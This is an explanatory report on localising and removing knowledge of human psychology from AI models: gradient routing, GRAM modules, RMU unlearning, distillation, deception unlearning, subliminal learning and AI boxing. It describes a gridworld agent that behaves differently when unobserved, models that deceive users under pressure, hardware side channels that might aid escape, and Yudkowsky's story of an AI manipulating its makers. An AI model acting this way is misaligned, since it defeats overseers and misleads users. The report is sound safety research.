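A developer who filters a corpus has to decide what to leave out before training starts, and has to train a new model to change that decision. The council might want to draft the public consultation with a version of its bus planner that understands residents, and draw the routes with a version that doesn't. It would be cheaper to train one model on everything and then remove knowledge from its weights. A developer using knowledge localisation prepares for this during training by making the chosen knowledge collect in one part of the weights. Unlearning starts from a finished model, in which the knowledge could be anywhere.

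### Gradient routing

During training, an algorithm adjusts each of a model's weights using a gradient, which measures how the prediction error would change if that weight changed slightly. Normally any text can change any weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes blocking some of these changes depending on the text. The whole network still contributes to each prediction, but text on a chosen subject changes only a reserved part of it. After training, the developer deletes that part and briefly trains the rest on ordinary text to repair the damage.

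A developer with perfect labels could just use them to filter. Routing is more attractive when the labels miss some of the text, as a toy example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model adds a general weight a and a reserved weight b to make its prediction. Both weights start at 0, and the right answer for texts about persuasion is 10. Labelled texts change only b, while texts the labels missed change a and b equally. If half the texts are labelled, all of them change b but only half change a, so training ends with b at about 6.7 and a at about 3.3. Deleting b leaves a prediction of about 3.3. A filter with the same labels would remove half the texts, but training on the other half would still bring the prediction to 10.

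Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the reserved part can predict text about a subject, little error is left for the general part to learn from, even on unlabeled texts. In a model with 303 million weights, they routed what the model learned from predicting the word "California" into one of the numbers its layers pass along. After training, the words most closely tied to that number included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed.

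They then tried to remove knowledge of forests from a small model that wrote children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, a fifth of the total. When only some of these stories were labeled, routing removed more than filtering did, even after the model had trained again on 64 stories from the forget set. But routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed. When every story was labeled correctly, filtering was the hardest method to reverse.

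In a larger test, on a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine". They deleted the reserved part, repaired the model, and retrained it on two documents about virology. Its loss on biology papers was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 higher on ordinary web text. Leaving the 20 words out of the score hardly changed the result, so the model had become worse at predicting more than those words.

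### Tolerating wrong labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method and measured how much knowledge gets past faulty labels. Their version, selective gradient masking, reserves a few units in every layer and handles text in three ways:

- Text with a label for the unwanted subject changes only the reserved units.
- Text with a label for other subjects passes through the network with the reserved units switched off, so the rest learns to work without them.
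- Text with an uncertain label trains the whole network as usual.

The original method blocked the error signal partway through the network, which distorted what other parts learned and still let some knowledge of the unwanted subject reach the general weights. Selective masking calculates every gradient normally, then discards those that would change the general weights.

The researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved units, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. The ratio of 965,000 to 144 million, which they call leakage, is 0.7%. For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because everything the filter misses trains the whole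 model. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when the labels missed up to 40% of the Spanish, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

Spanish is easy to remove because it shares few words with English. Biology on Wikipedia is harder, because an automatic classifier gives each article one label and articles about other subjects also contain plenty of biology. At any given error on general topics, selective masking left a model with 254 million weights worse at biology than a filter that removed every biology article. It also removed biology more effectively than a filter that cut medicine, chemistry and the environment as well, while keeping more knowledge of those three subjects. Selective masking needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

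Psychology resembles biology in this respect, but it is far more widespread. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia text, and according to the paper, even that is probably a larger share than a dangerous subject would have in real training data.

### Modules that switch on and off

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, extends routing to several subjects at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, start from an ordinary language model, in which each layer contains a block that processes every token separately. They keep a large core version of this block and add a small module beside it for each subject. The output of the layer is the sum of the outputs of the active parts:

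h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its part is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. If only the virology module is on, the layer adds that module's output to the core's. The developer removes virology by setting that module's m to 0.

The label on each batch of training text determines which parts are active and which ones learn. These are the rules in the main test on real subjects:

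| Text in the batch | Active parts | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core and, with a probability of 20%, one random module | All active parts |
| One special subject | The core and that subject's module | The module always, the core with a probability of 50% |

Occasionally turning on a random module trains the core to work with or without modules. A developer can also let the core learn from special subjects with some probability. In an experiment with stories, raising that probability from 0 to 100% improved performance on the subjects the developer wanted to keep, but also left more knowledge of the removed subjects in the core.

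Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio, the measure that Rathi and Radford used for medical text. Let s(ℓ) be the number of training steps after which an ordinary model reaches the loss ℓ on a given subject. The compute ratio of an altered model is then

s(loss of the altered model) / s(final loss of the ordinary model).

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology is 3.0 after 2,000 steps and 2.6 at the end. An altered model with a loss of 3.0 has a compute ratio of 2,000/10,000, or 0.2. The ratio is more informative than the 0.4 difference in loss, because loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so the same difference can correspond to very different amounts of training.

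The story experiment used two million children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules. Retained topics had an average compute ratio of 0.95 with GRAM and 0.96 with separate models trained on filtered stories. The ratios for removed topics were surprisingly high. When the researchers kept stories about aliens and removed those about deadlines, the deadline stories still had a ratio of 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering.

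The filtered model never trained on the deadline stories, so faulty removal cannot explain its 0.65. Most of what helps a model predict a story about a deadline, such as grammar, simple words and characters who want something, also appears in stories on other topics. In one sample, the prompt described a boy with ten minutes left before a fireworks show. With the deadline module on, the model continued with a ticking clock. With it off, the model could still write about a nervous child. The boy set up his firework in the yard and worried that it might explode, but he was no longer in a hurry. Removing knowledge of people would probably leave even more behind, since nearly every story teaches some of it.

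For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added 40 million tokens on each of four subjects, which were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM kept and removed these subjects about as well as filtering did. It produced five versions of the model from one training run, whereas filtering needed five runs to produce the same versions. The four modules can also be turned on or off in 16 combinations, and turning on several at once did not hurt performance, although they had never been on together during training.

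A simpler method, which trains the core on general text alone and then adds a small set of extra weights for each subject, did about as well as GRAM on most measures. GRAM did better when half the training text had no labels. In that case, the removed subjects in models with 400 million weights had a compute ratio of 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or the simpler method.

The researchers also compared seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and increased the training data in proportion. At larger sizes, filtered models and GRAM models fell further behind ordinary ones on the removed subjects but kept up on the rest. Roland and colleagues speculate that this is because small models improve on virology papers mostly by learning general language, which they can also learn from other text. Large models would already have learned the language, so more of their improvement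 would come from virology itself.

If that is right, the trend may not hold for everyday psychology, because models of every size would still learn it from the remaining text. The study also had only one run at each of the two largest sizes, and GRAM's score for retained virology at 5 billion weights is unreliable because the training procedure changed. The researchers didn't test whether the separation survives later training to follow instructions or training on human feedback. This matters for knowledge of people because the core would learn from human feedback what reviewers like, after the modules had finished separating out knowledge.

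### Misdirecting a finished model

Unlike all these methods, which have to be in place before training starts, unlearning can begin with a model that already exists. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents the full WMDP test, whose 4,157 questions cover computer security and chemistry as well as the biology in O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiment. It also presents an unlearning method that later papers call representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU.

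RMU changes a model's internal activity. As Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) set out in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, training reduces the sum

L = L_forget + α × L_retain.

For each token in the forget set, L_forget is the squared distance between the model's activations at a chosen layer and a fixed target, c × u, where u is a random direction and c sets its magnitude. For each token in the retain set, L_retain is the squared distance between the updated model's activations and the original model's. The coefficient α weights L_retain.

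Suppose a layer has only two numbers instead of thousands, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A token in a virology paper produces the activity (1, −2), which adds 5² + 10², or 125, to the forget loss. Training pushes the activity towards (6, 8). Since every token in the forget set has the same target, the later layers receive less and less information about which token it was. If the activity for a token from an ordinary article moves from (3, 1) to (3, 2), this adds 1 × α to the loss, so training pulls the activity back towards (3, 1).

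Li and colleagues reported that the method greatly reduced scores on the dangerous questions and mostly preserved general ability. They also tried and failed to recover the knowledge with adversarial prompts and with probes of the model's internal activity. They took this as evidence that the removal was robust.

Further training gave a different result. Shilov and colleagues measured how much biology text their Wikipedia models needed to become as good at biology as an ordinary model. The RMU model needed 13 million tokens, the selective masking model 92 million, and the two filtered models 85 and 92 million.

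### Testing whether information is gone

Even a fast recovery is hard to interpret, because the extra training may teach the model the facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They start from a strict definition. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the model's original weights and U(θ) its weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

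I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 and not in 1948, the weights after unlearning should show no sign of the difference.

Nobody can calculate how much knowledge remains in a real model's weights after unlearning, so researchers estimate it. They choose facts that cannot be worked out from each other, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. If it can now recall those, they must still have been in its weights, because the retraining facts do not reveal them.

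Deeb and Roger calculate a recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on the remaining questions by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model scores 80% and the unlearned one 72%, the recovery rate is 90%. They tested RMU and two other methods on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged other abilities. Stronger unlearning often did not help. With RMU, retraining restored the forgotten years even when the model had lost most of its general performance.

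Two of the researchers' sets of facts concern people and societies, so this is some of the most direct evidence on removing such knowledge. One set contains major events of the twentieth century. The other contains invented names with random birth years, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate for these birth years was below 35% with two of the three methods, but high with RMU. Facts taught by fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, and tests that rely on fine-tuned facts can make unlearning look better than it is.

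A model that had never seen the birth years served as a check on the method. It scored at most 31.2% after the retraining, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the retraining itself taught it little about the remaining answers.

Deeb and Roger give the manipulation of humans as one reason for unlearning, but their test cannot easily measure whether the knowledge behind it has been removed. The test needs facts that are independent of each other, and they note that it does not work for skills such as programming. Psychology has the same problem, because a model that learns from some of the questions that people dislike losing money could use this to answer others about insurance or bus fares. Failure to recover the facts would not prove that they were gone either, since the model might still store each one in a different place.

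### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

Unlearning might leave so much behind because it trains the model to give different outputs without removing the old knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean and another on English alone. The English model's outputs were the ideal target for unlearning Korean, so they trained the bilingual model to imitate them on both languages until the two models gave almost identical predictions. When both models were later trained on Korean, the former bilingual model learned it much faster because its weights still held some knowledge of the language.

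A new network that started with random weights and was trained to imitate the same English model's outputs, a process known as distillation, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model itself. This result suggests a way to make ordinary unlearning last. The developer first suppresses the knowledge in a trained model, then distils that model into a new network. The new network learns from the old one's outputs, so it doesn't pick up the suppressed knowledge.

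Lee and colleagues tried this with RMU and two other unlearning methods. They tested it on Korean and on arithmetic, where they aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Distillation made relearning slower in every case, and sometimes almost as slow as in a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on how well the initial unlearning had worked. On arithmetic, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for the best method, and the distilled model was also easier to retrain.

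Training a new network from scratch costs a great deal, so the researchers also tested a cheaper version that only partly erases the old one. Each weight θ becomes

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is a random number, β sets the amount of noise and α sets how much of the old weight to erase. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus 0.06 × N. The damaged network then learns to imitate the suppressed model. At its strongest setting, this was as hard to reverse as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computing power. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues report that it also made unlearning more robust on the WMDP questions.

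For knowledge of people, the difficulty would move to the first step, suppressing that knowledge in the original model. Distillation removes only the knowledge that doesn't show in the suppressed model's outputs. If that model still writes a tactful apology or a convincing quarrel between neighbours, the new network will learn about people from them. The developer would have to suppress psychology in all kinds of text without making the text useless for teaching anything else.

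### Facts and social behaviour

Most unlearning research deals with facts and technical skills, but two studies from 2026 suggest that social behaviour needs different methods. Atil and colleagues compared dangerous knowledge with toxic language in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Applying an objective like RMU's to toxic language reduced toxicity by only 2–3%.

They then trained probes to find the direction in each layer's activity that best separated toxic text from other text. These directions differed considerably between layers, so no single direction would work for the whole network. They chose nine layers at different depths and trained the model to keep each layer's activity on toxic text at right angles to that layer's toxic direction. This reduced toxicity by 6–24%, depending on the model, which was clearly better than RMU but left most of the toxicity in place.

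Deception is a more relevant case, because it depends on a model's estimate of what somebody wants to hear. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) gives the example of a model that can correctly state where Concorde was assembled, but agrees with a user's wrong guess when instructed to please the user. Unlearning has to remove the model's habit of giving a false answer under pressure while preserving its ability to give the right one.

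Their forget set therefore consists of pairs, each containing the same question with and without pressure. They kept a pair only if the model answered honestly in one case and deceptively in the other. Making the deceptive answers less likely only halved one model's rate of deception, from 50.4% to 25%. Training the models to answer under pressure exactly as they did without it removed nearly all of the deception, but also caused what the researchers call context blindness. Because the honest answers came from conversations without the pressure, the models learned to ignore their instructions in general. They even gave away secrets they were supposed to help keep, such as a surprise.

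Tang and Khanna's own method, PACT, adds a short passage to the model's reasoning that describes the pressure and a decision not to give in to it. It also trains the model on harmless instructions that the model should still follow. They tested PACT on QwQ and on a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, each with 32 billion weights.

| | Deceptive answers under pressure (QwQ, R1) | Secrets kept, out of 30 | Harmless instructions followed |
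|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 66.6%, 50.4% | 27, 28 | 94.2%, 82.4% |
| Trained on answers given without pressure | 0.7%, 2.5% | 2, 2 | 74.8%, 54.8% |
| PACT | 1.0%, 2.5% | 28, 25 | 93.6%, 81.4% |

PACT removes a harmful use of psychology but leaves the model's knowledge of psychology in place. The model still has to recognise that the user wants agreement, and to keep a secret it needs some understanding of who knows what. For a developer who mainly fears deception, this avoids the loss of usefulness that worried Shah, but the model keeps everything it would need to deceive again.

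The change is easy to reverse. Tang and Khanna found that ten steps of training on deceptive answers raised the rate of deception, as counted automatically, from 2.9% to 59.3% in QwQ and from 6.8% to 78.6% in the R1 model. Training on the same examples had much less effect on the original models when they were tested on questions they had answered honestly, which suggests that the old habit was still easy to recover. Training a related method to withstand such an attack made it more resistant, but also worsened its context blindness.

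### A module for knowledge of people

None of these localisation experiments had a separate module for knowledge of people. The closest was the "Cultural Traditions" module in the GRAM story experiment, which covered a narrow range of social facts, while psychology remained in the core.

A developer could try it by labelling the clearest sources, such as psychology textbooks, sales manuals and advice columns, and hoping that the module would absorb the rest. The spread from "California" to "Sacramento" is some evidence that this could work. But in the tests with missing labels, the unlabelled text was of the same kind as the labelled text. Here, the unlabelled text about people would include things very different from a textbook, such as a thread about late buses. If the textbook material does little to help predict the thread, the core will learn from the thread as usual.

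The size of the subject is another problem. In the 800-million-weight test, each special subject made up 0.25% of the training tokens, and its module was a tenth as wide as the core. Text about people might make up a large share of a web corpus, in which case its module would need to be much bigger. The core would then have less text to learn from on its own and might work badly without the module.

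Knowledge of overseers and tests seems a better candidate, for the same reasons that make it easier to filter. Routing might also help with what a system learns from being overseen. Cloud and colleagues trained a simulated agent on a small grid that contained a diamond, which they wanted it to reach, and a ghost, which they wanted it to avoid. The agent could see which squares were under oversight. With ordinary training, it learned to avoid the ghost under oversight and to head for a nearby ghost otherwise. The researchers then used the episodes with oversight to train separate parts for the two goals and switched off the ghost part. The agent now headed for the diamond even without oversight, although it could still tell when it was being watched.

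A psychology module would be useful for research even if some of its knowledge leaked into the rest of the model. A developer could have the same bus planner design a network with the module on and another with it off, then compare the two. Repeating the comparison on persuasion tasks would show whether the planner loses its ability to manipulate before its ability to plan.

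## How removed knowledge comes back

Retraining can restore knowledge that a developer has removed, but someone has to do this deliberately and supply the text. Knowledge can also return by accident. A bus-planning model trained without any text about persuasion might infer some of it from the remaining text, read about it in the council's files, or learn it from training exercises that another model wrote.

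### Inferring a fact that no document states

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can infer a fact from hints scattered across its training data. They gave five cities meaningless labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 5,045 statements per city about its distance and direction from known cities. For example, City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the labelled city, so none was close enough to reveal its identity.

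The distance from Sydney only places Paris somewhere on a circle. A distance from a second city narrows this to two points, and a third distance usually decides between them. When asked which city a label stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They gave the right local food a 57% probability when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The models did not write out any reasoning, so an overseer reading their output could not have seen how they reached the answer.

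GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. Both were unreliable, especially when the hidden fact was complicated, and Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of that time were unlikely to make the harder inferences that matter for safety. Those models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones can infer.

GPT-3.5 already knew where Paris is and what people eat there. The training data hid only which label stood for Paris. If a developer had removed every mention of Paris, the model might still have worked out that there was a city at that location, but it could not have named the food. Likewise, a model could apply a little psychology to new cases, but it would have no such knowledge to build on if it had read nothing about human feelings. Inference is therefore a bigger problem when a filter leaves plenty of psychology in the training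 data, as any realistic filter would.

Models can also infer things about their own training. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to choose risky options and could then, in some circumstances, describe themselves as risky. A developer who filters out all text about AI training may still end up with a model that can infer what its training rewarded.

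Some of these inferences will be false. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, found in five models that the same mechanism produces both correct and incorrect conclusions, because models associate ideas whether or not one causes the other. A planner that inferred human psychology from what remained in its training data might therefore misjudge people, which would make it worse at manipulating them but also at planning bus services.

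### Traces of people in the things they make

A system can learn what people want from the way they have left their surroundings. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that Alice sends to a purple door, forgetting to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

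Rohin Shah, who later debated human models with Garrabrant, and his colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm. For each guess θ about what Alice values, it adds up the probabilities of all the paths she might have taken that would leave the room in its present state s:

p(s | θ) = Σ p(path | θ)

It then chooses the θ that makes the present state most likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice would always walk around the vase if she cared about it, but would have broken it by now with a probability of 75% if she didn't. An intact vase is then four times as likely if she cares, which is a likelihood ratio of four. If the robot began with even odds, they are now 4 to 1 that she cares. The carpet looks much the same whether or not she minds stepping on it, so its likelihood ratio is close to one and the robot learns almost nothing about whether she minds.

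In simulations, the robot avoided the vase. In another test it had no instructions, but it found two apples in a basket near some apple trees and harvested more. The robot did break the vase when it stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would have been intact there whatever she valued, so the robot had no evidence that she cared about it.

Code and proofs contain similar evidence of what people value. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards, which people know not to knock over because somebody obviously put a lot of effort into building it. A long proof in a library such as Mathlib is also evidence that somebody thought the theorem was worth the effort. Even a bus timetable that adds a service to the railway station on Friday afternoons suggests that people like to go away for the weekend.

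A system needs some prior knowledge to read these traces. Shah and colleagues told the algorithm how the simulated world works and which of its features might matter. They also assumed that Alice chooses almost at random between equally good options but nearly always takes one that is much better. A system with no idea how agents behave could not draw the same conclusions, which is one more reason to worry about the general reasoning about agents that Garrabrant and Shah discussed. The traces mostly show what people want, and contain much less about how to change people's minds, except where the material includes messages and arguments.

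### Supplying the knowledge in a prompt

Filtering training data does not stop a model from using what it reads later. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a paper about dangerous biology. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A search tool could supply the same kind of text.

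This test mainly measures reading comprehension, and knowledge of psychology may be harder to supply in a prompt than a fact about a virus. Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of their training statements into GPT-3.5's prompt, and the model essentially failed to identify the hidden cities. They did not let it reason in writing, and GPT-4 did better in early trials, so the limit may not apply to newer models. But a fact stated in one sentence is easier to use than one the model must infer from hundreds of examples, and models seem to learn much of what they know about psychology from examples.

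O'Brien and colleagues found that a second safeguard, circuit breaking, could prevent filtered models from using the abstracts. Circuit breaking trains a model to produce scrambled internal activity when it processes text on a forbidden subject. But when the researchers also retrained the models on the dangerous papers, every combination of defences failed. Circuit breaking would also be awkward for blocking knowledge of people, because an AI bus planner that could not process text about people could not read a passenger's complaint.

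O'Brien and colleagues point out that giving a model a search tool adds little danger in biology, since a user who wants the information could search for it without the model. This argument doesn't apply if the danger comes from the model itself, because a system that reads a guide to persuasion could use it on the people who gave it access.

A developer who keeps control of the model can at least decide what it reads. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a sensitive database only when it works for trusted users. A council could likewise attach residents' letters when asking the model to help draft a consultation, but not when asking for a route map. Any conversation with residents would still show the model how they write and argue, and their reactions could teach it what influences them.

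### Learning from another model's output

Developers often use one model to write training data for another. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that such data can pass on traits it does not appear to contain, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of numbers such as 192, 437, 362. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model but never sees the instruction, trains on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

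A simpler experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) helps explain how this is possible. A network learns to recognise handwritten digits and also has some spare, untrained outputs. A second network, with the same starting weights as the first, learns only to copy those spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognises digits much better than chance, although it has never trained on images of digits.

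Suppose the network has a single shared weight w, which starts at 1. Its digit output is 2w and its spare output is 5w. Learning about digits moves the teacher's w to 3, so its spare output rises from 5 to 15. A student that learns to copy the 15 must also move its w to 3, which gives it the teacher's digit output of 6. In a network with different random weights, the spare output might be −5w. Copying the 15 would then move w to −3, and the digit output would be −6 instead of the teacher's 6.

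This fits the original finding that teacher and student must share a base model. For example, the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since found that the effect can cross between models, but usually much more weakly. They counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

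| Teacher and student (small models) | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

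A shared base model mattered less, and gave no consistent advantage, when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. These probabilities contain far more information than the tokens the teacher chose, but they can include those of the animal names themselves. In one test between Pythia models of different sizes, the effect almost disappeared when Tang and colleagues excluded the names.

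Researchers have also disagreed about how fragile the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They also found that it depends on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt began with the same standard instruction as in training, but in only 12.9% without it.

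Feng and colleagues showed that the first claim was too strong. Transfer weakens as the number of added weights grows, but training all the weights can also produce it, given far more data. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats, a student named the cat 3% of the time when all its weights were trained and 87% of the time when it had the smallest set of added weights. Limiting how much a student can change therefore doesn't protect against transfer.

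The student that came to prefer owls had already learned what an owl was, so it gained only a preference. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills can also pass from teacher to student this way. They trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words, had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests, and removed anything that mentioned counting letters or spelling. A student trained on those answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a student trained on an ordinary model's answers stayed at 26.6%. When training changed only the attention layers of both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%.

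The student could already count letters a little, so Dubiński and colleagues also tested a skill it lacked entirely. They taught the teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network. The student learned part of this skill from unrelated lists of words, but only when it was trained on the teacher's probabilities. Its predictions then accounted for 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. A student trained on the words alone learned to answer with four numbers, but its predictions were useless.

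Nobody has shown that a model with no knowledge of human psychology can acquire it this way. Still, a developer who wants a model without this knowledge has good reason to start from fresh weights and to avoid training on the probabilities of a model that has it. Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh network replaces all the old weights, while a version that takes less compute keeps some of them.

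A more ordinary risk is that prose written by one model can pass its preferences to another. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a fondness for the United Kingdom, for example, passed between different models through answers to everyday requests, even after a filter had removed every answer that seemed to hint at it. Readers could later find faint traces of the preference in the text. An invented world written by today's models would have the same problem on a far larger scale.

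### How much a strong reasoner could infer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *That Alien Message* (2008) that a sufficiently intelligent system could learn a lot from very little data. In his story, people are on average much cleverer than today, and the stars begin to flicker, one each second. Over nearly seven weeks, they transmit about 4.2 million bits. Scientists spend decades studying this message and a few later ones, and work out that they are pictures of a world with different physics. The senders turn out to be slow-witted, tentacled creatures running a simulation that contains the Earth. People infer how the creatures think, talk them into granting internet access, and start building machines in the creatures' world before the creatures suspect anything.

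The people represent a fast and capable AI, and the creatures represent its developers. Yudkowsky accepted that a given amount of data limits what anyone can infer from it, but thought the limit was far higher than most people imagine. For example, 33 bits are enough to pick one person out of eight billion. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

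The researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, argued in *Side-channels* (2022) that developers can still keep a system ignorant of chosen facts, such as human psychology or virology. Every training input would have to be just as likely in a universe where "octopus minds made of organosilicon" had built the AI and atoms followed different laws. The argument rests on the same rule as the example of Alice's vase:

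new odds = old odds × P(data | human makers) / P(data | octopus makers)

If the two probabilities are equal, the likelihood ratio is one and the odds do not change. Greater intelligence makes no difference, because the data contains no evidence either way. Yudkowsky had conceded this in his essay, writing that a bit carries no information about a quantity with which it has zero correlation. The two arguments are therefore compatible, and the practical question is which training data meets the equal-probability condition.

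Davidad's best example is self-play in Go. If the rules, the program and its starting numbers are fixed, octopuses running the program would get exactly the same games as people, so the games add no evidence about who built the program. The rules add a little, because people chose this game and board size, and octopuses might have chosen others. The table applies this test to other kinds of training data.

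| Training data | As likely with octopus makers? | What it reveals about its makers |
|---|---|---|
| Go self-play | Yes, once the rules and program are fixed | Their choice of game |
| Brackets and random grids | Nearly | A few design choices, such as the grid size |
| Simulated collisions of random shapes | Nearly | An interest in ordinary mechanics |
| Mathlib | No | Which theorems they value and how they name them |
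| Proteins and genomes | No | The chemistry of life on Earth, including human bodies |
| Code from GitHub | No | Customs, mistakes, complaints |
| Web pages | No | Nearly everything |

A large set of code can identify its makers beyond reasonable doubt even if each line looks neutral, because small differences add up. Suppose human programmers are only 1% more likely than octopuses to write each line of a program, and that the lines are independent. After 10,000 lines, the likelihood ratio is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³.

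However, a system could know that humans wrote the code without knowing how to persuade them. Davidad's condition is also stricter than necessary for a developer who cares only about psychology. Protein sequences fail it because octopuses made of silicon compounds would have different proteins. A more useful comparison would be with makers who have human bodies but different minds, such as people immune to flattery. Their proteins would be much the same as ours, so protein data would nearly pass, but a collection of letters to the council would still fail.

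The condition covers only the data that developers supply, but a program might also learn something from the computer it runs on. Davidad would therefore remove access to clocks, networks and random numbers, so that the same inputs always give the same result. Commenters on his post replied that ordinary arithmetic can leak details of the machine. For example, many computers give slightly different results for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), so rounding errors can reveal how a computer divided up a long sum. Others pointed to hardware faults that a program might use as a clock.

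Davidad thought such faults would reveal almost nothing. He cited rates of 0.2 to 20 memory errors per billion device-hours and estimated that training GPT-3 took 1 to 3 million device-hours. Even the highest figures give an average of 0.06 errors over the whole training run, and a random error carries no information about people. Such leaks seem a very poor way for a system to learn psychology, though they might help it break out of its computer.

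Restricting the data limits the system's usefulness far more than the precautions against hardware leaks do. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* (2022), a post that builds on davidad's, claims that both can be implemented with "no performance penalty". Davidad made that claim only about running the computation predictably, and described the restriction on data as a real trade-off. Designing a faster computer chip, for example, requires information about existing factories, materials and software, none of which would be the same in the octopuses' universe.

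The system would also have to remain ignorant of humans after training. The people in Yudkowsky's story can act only once the creatures tell them how to reply. Similarly, a planner trained only on Go and random grids would know almost nothing about the council, but it would start learning as soon as someone gave it a street map and a table of passengers' trips.

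## How much manipulation depends on knowledge of people

A bus planner that starts out knowing nothing about residents could still learn to manipulate them from the way they respond. Manipulating people takes some knowledge of them, which a system can have in advance or pick up during contact. It also takes a channel, meaning some way to affect what people see or experience, and a reason to try, such as an instruction or a reward that favours it. In short, manipulation requires

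a reason **and** a channel **and** (prior knowledge **or** learning during contact).

Human-sparse training, filtering and unlearning all reduce what a system knows about people before it interacts with them. The better the system can make up for this by learning from people's responses, the less protection these methods give against manipulation.

### Persuading a bot and persuading people

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model learns about somebody during a conversation and uses what it learns. It uses a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals by revealing some facts and withholding others.

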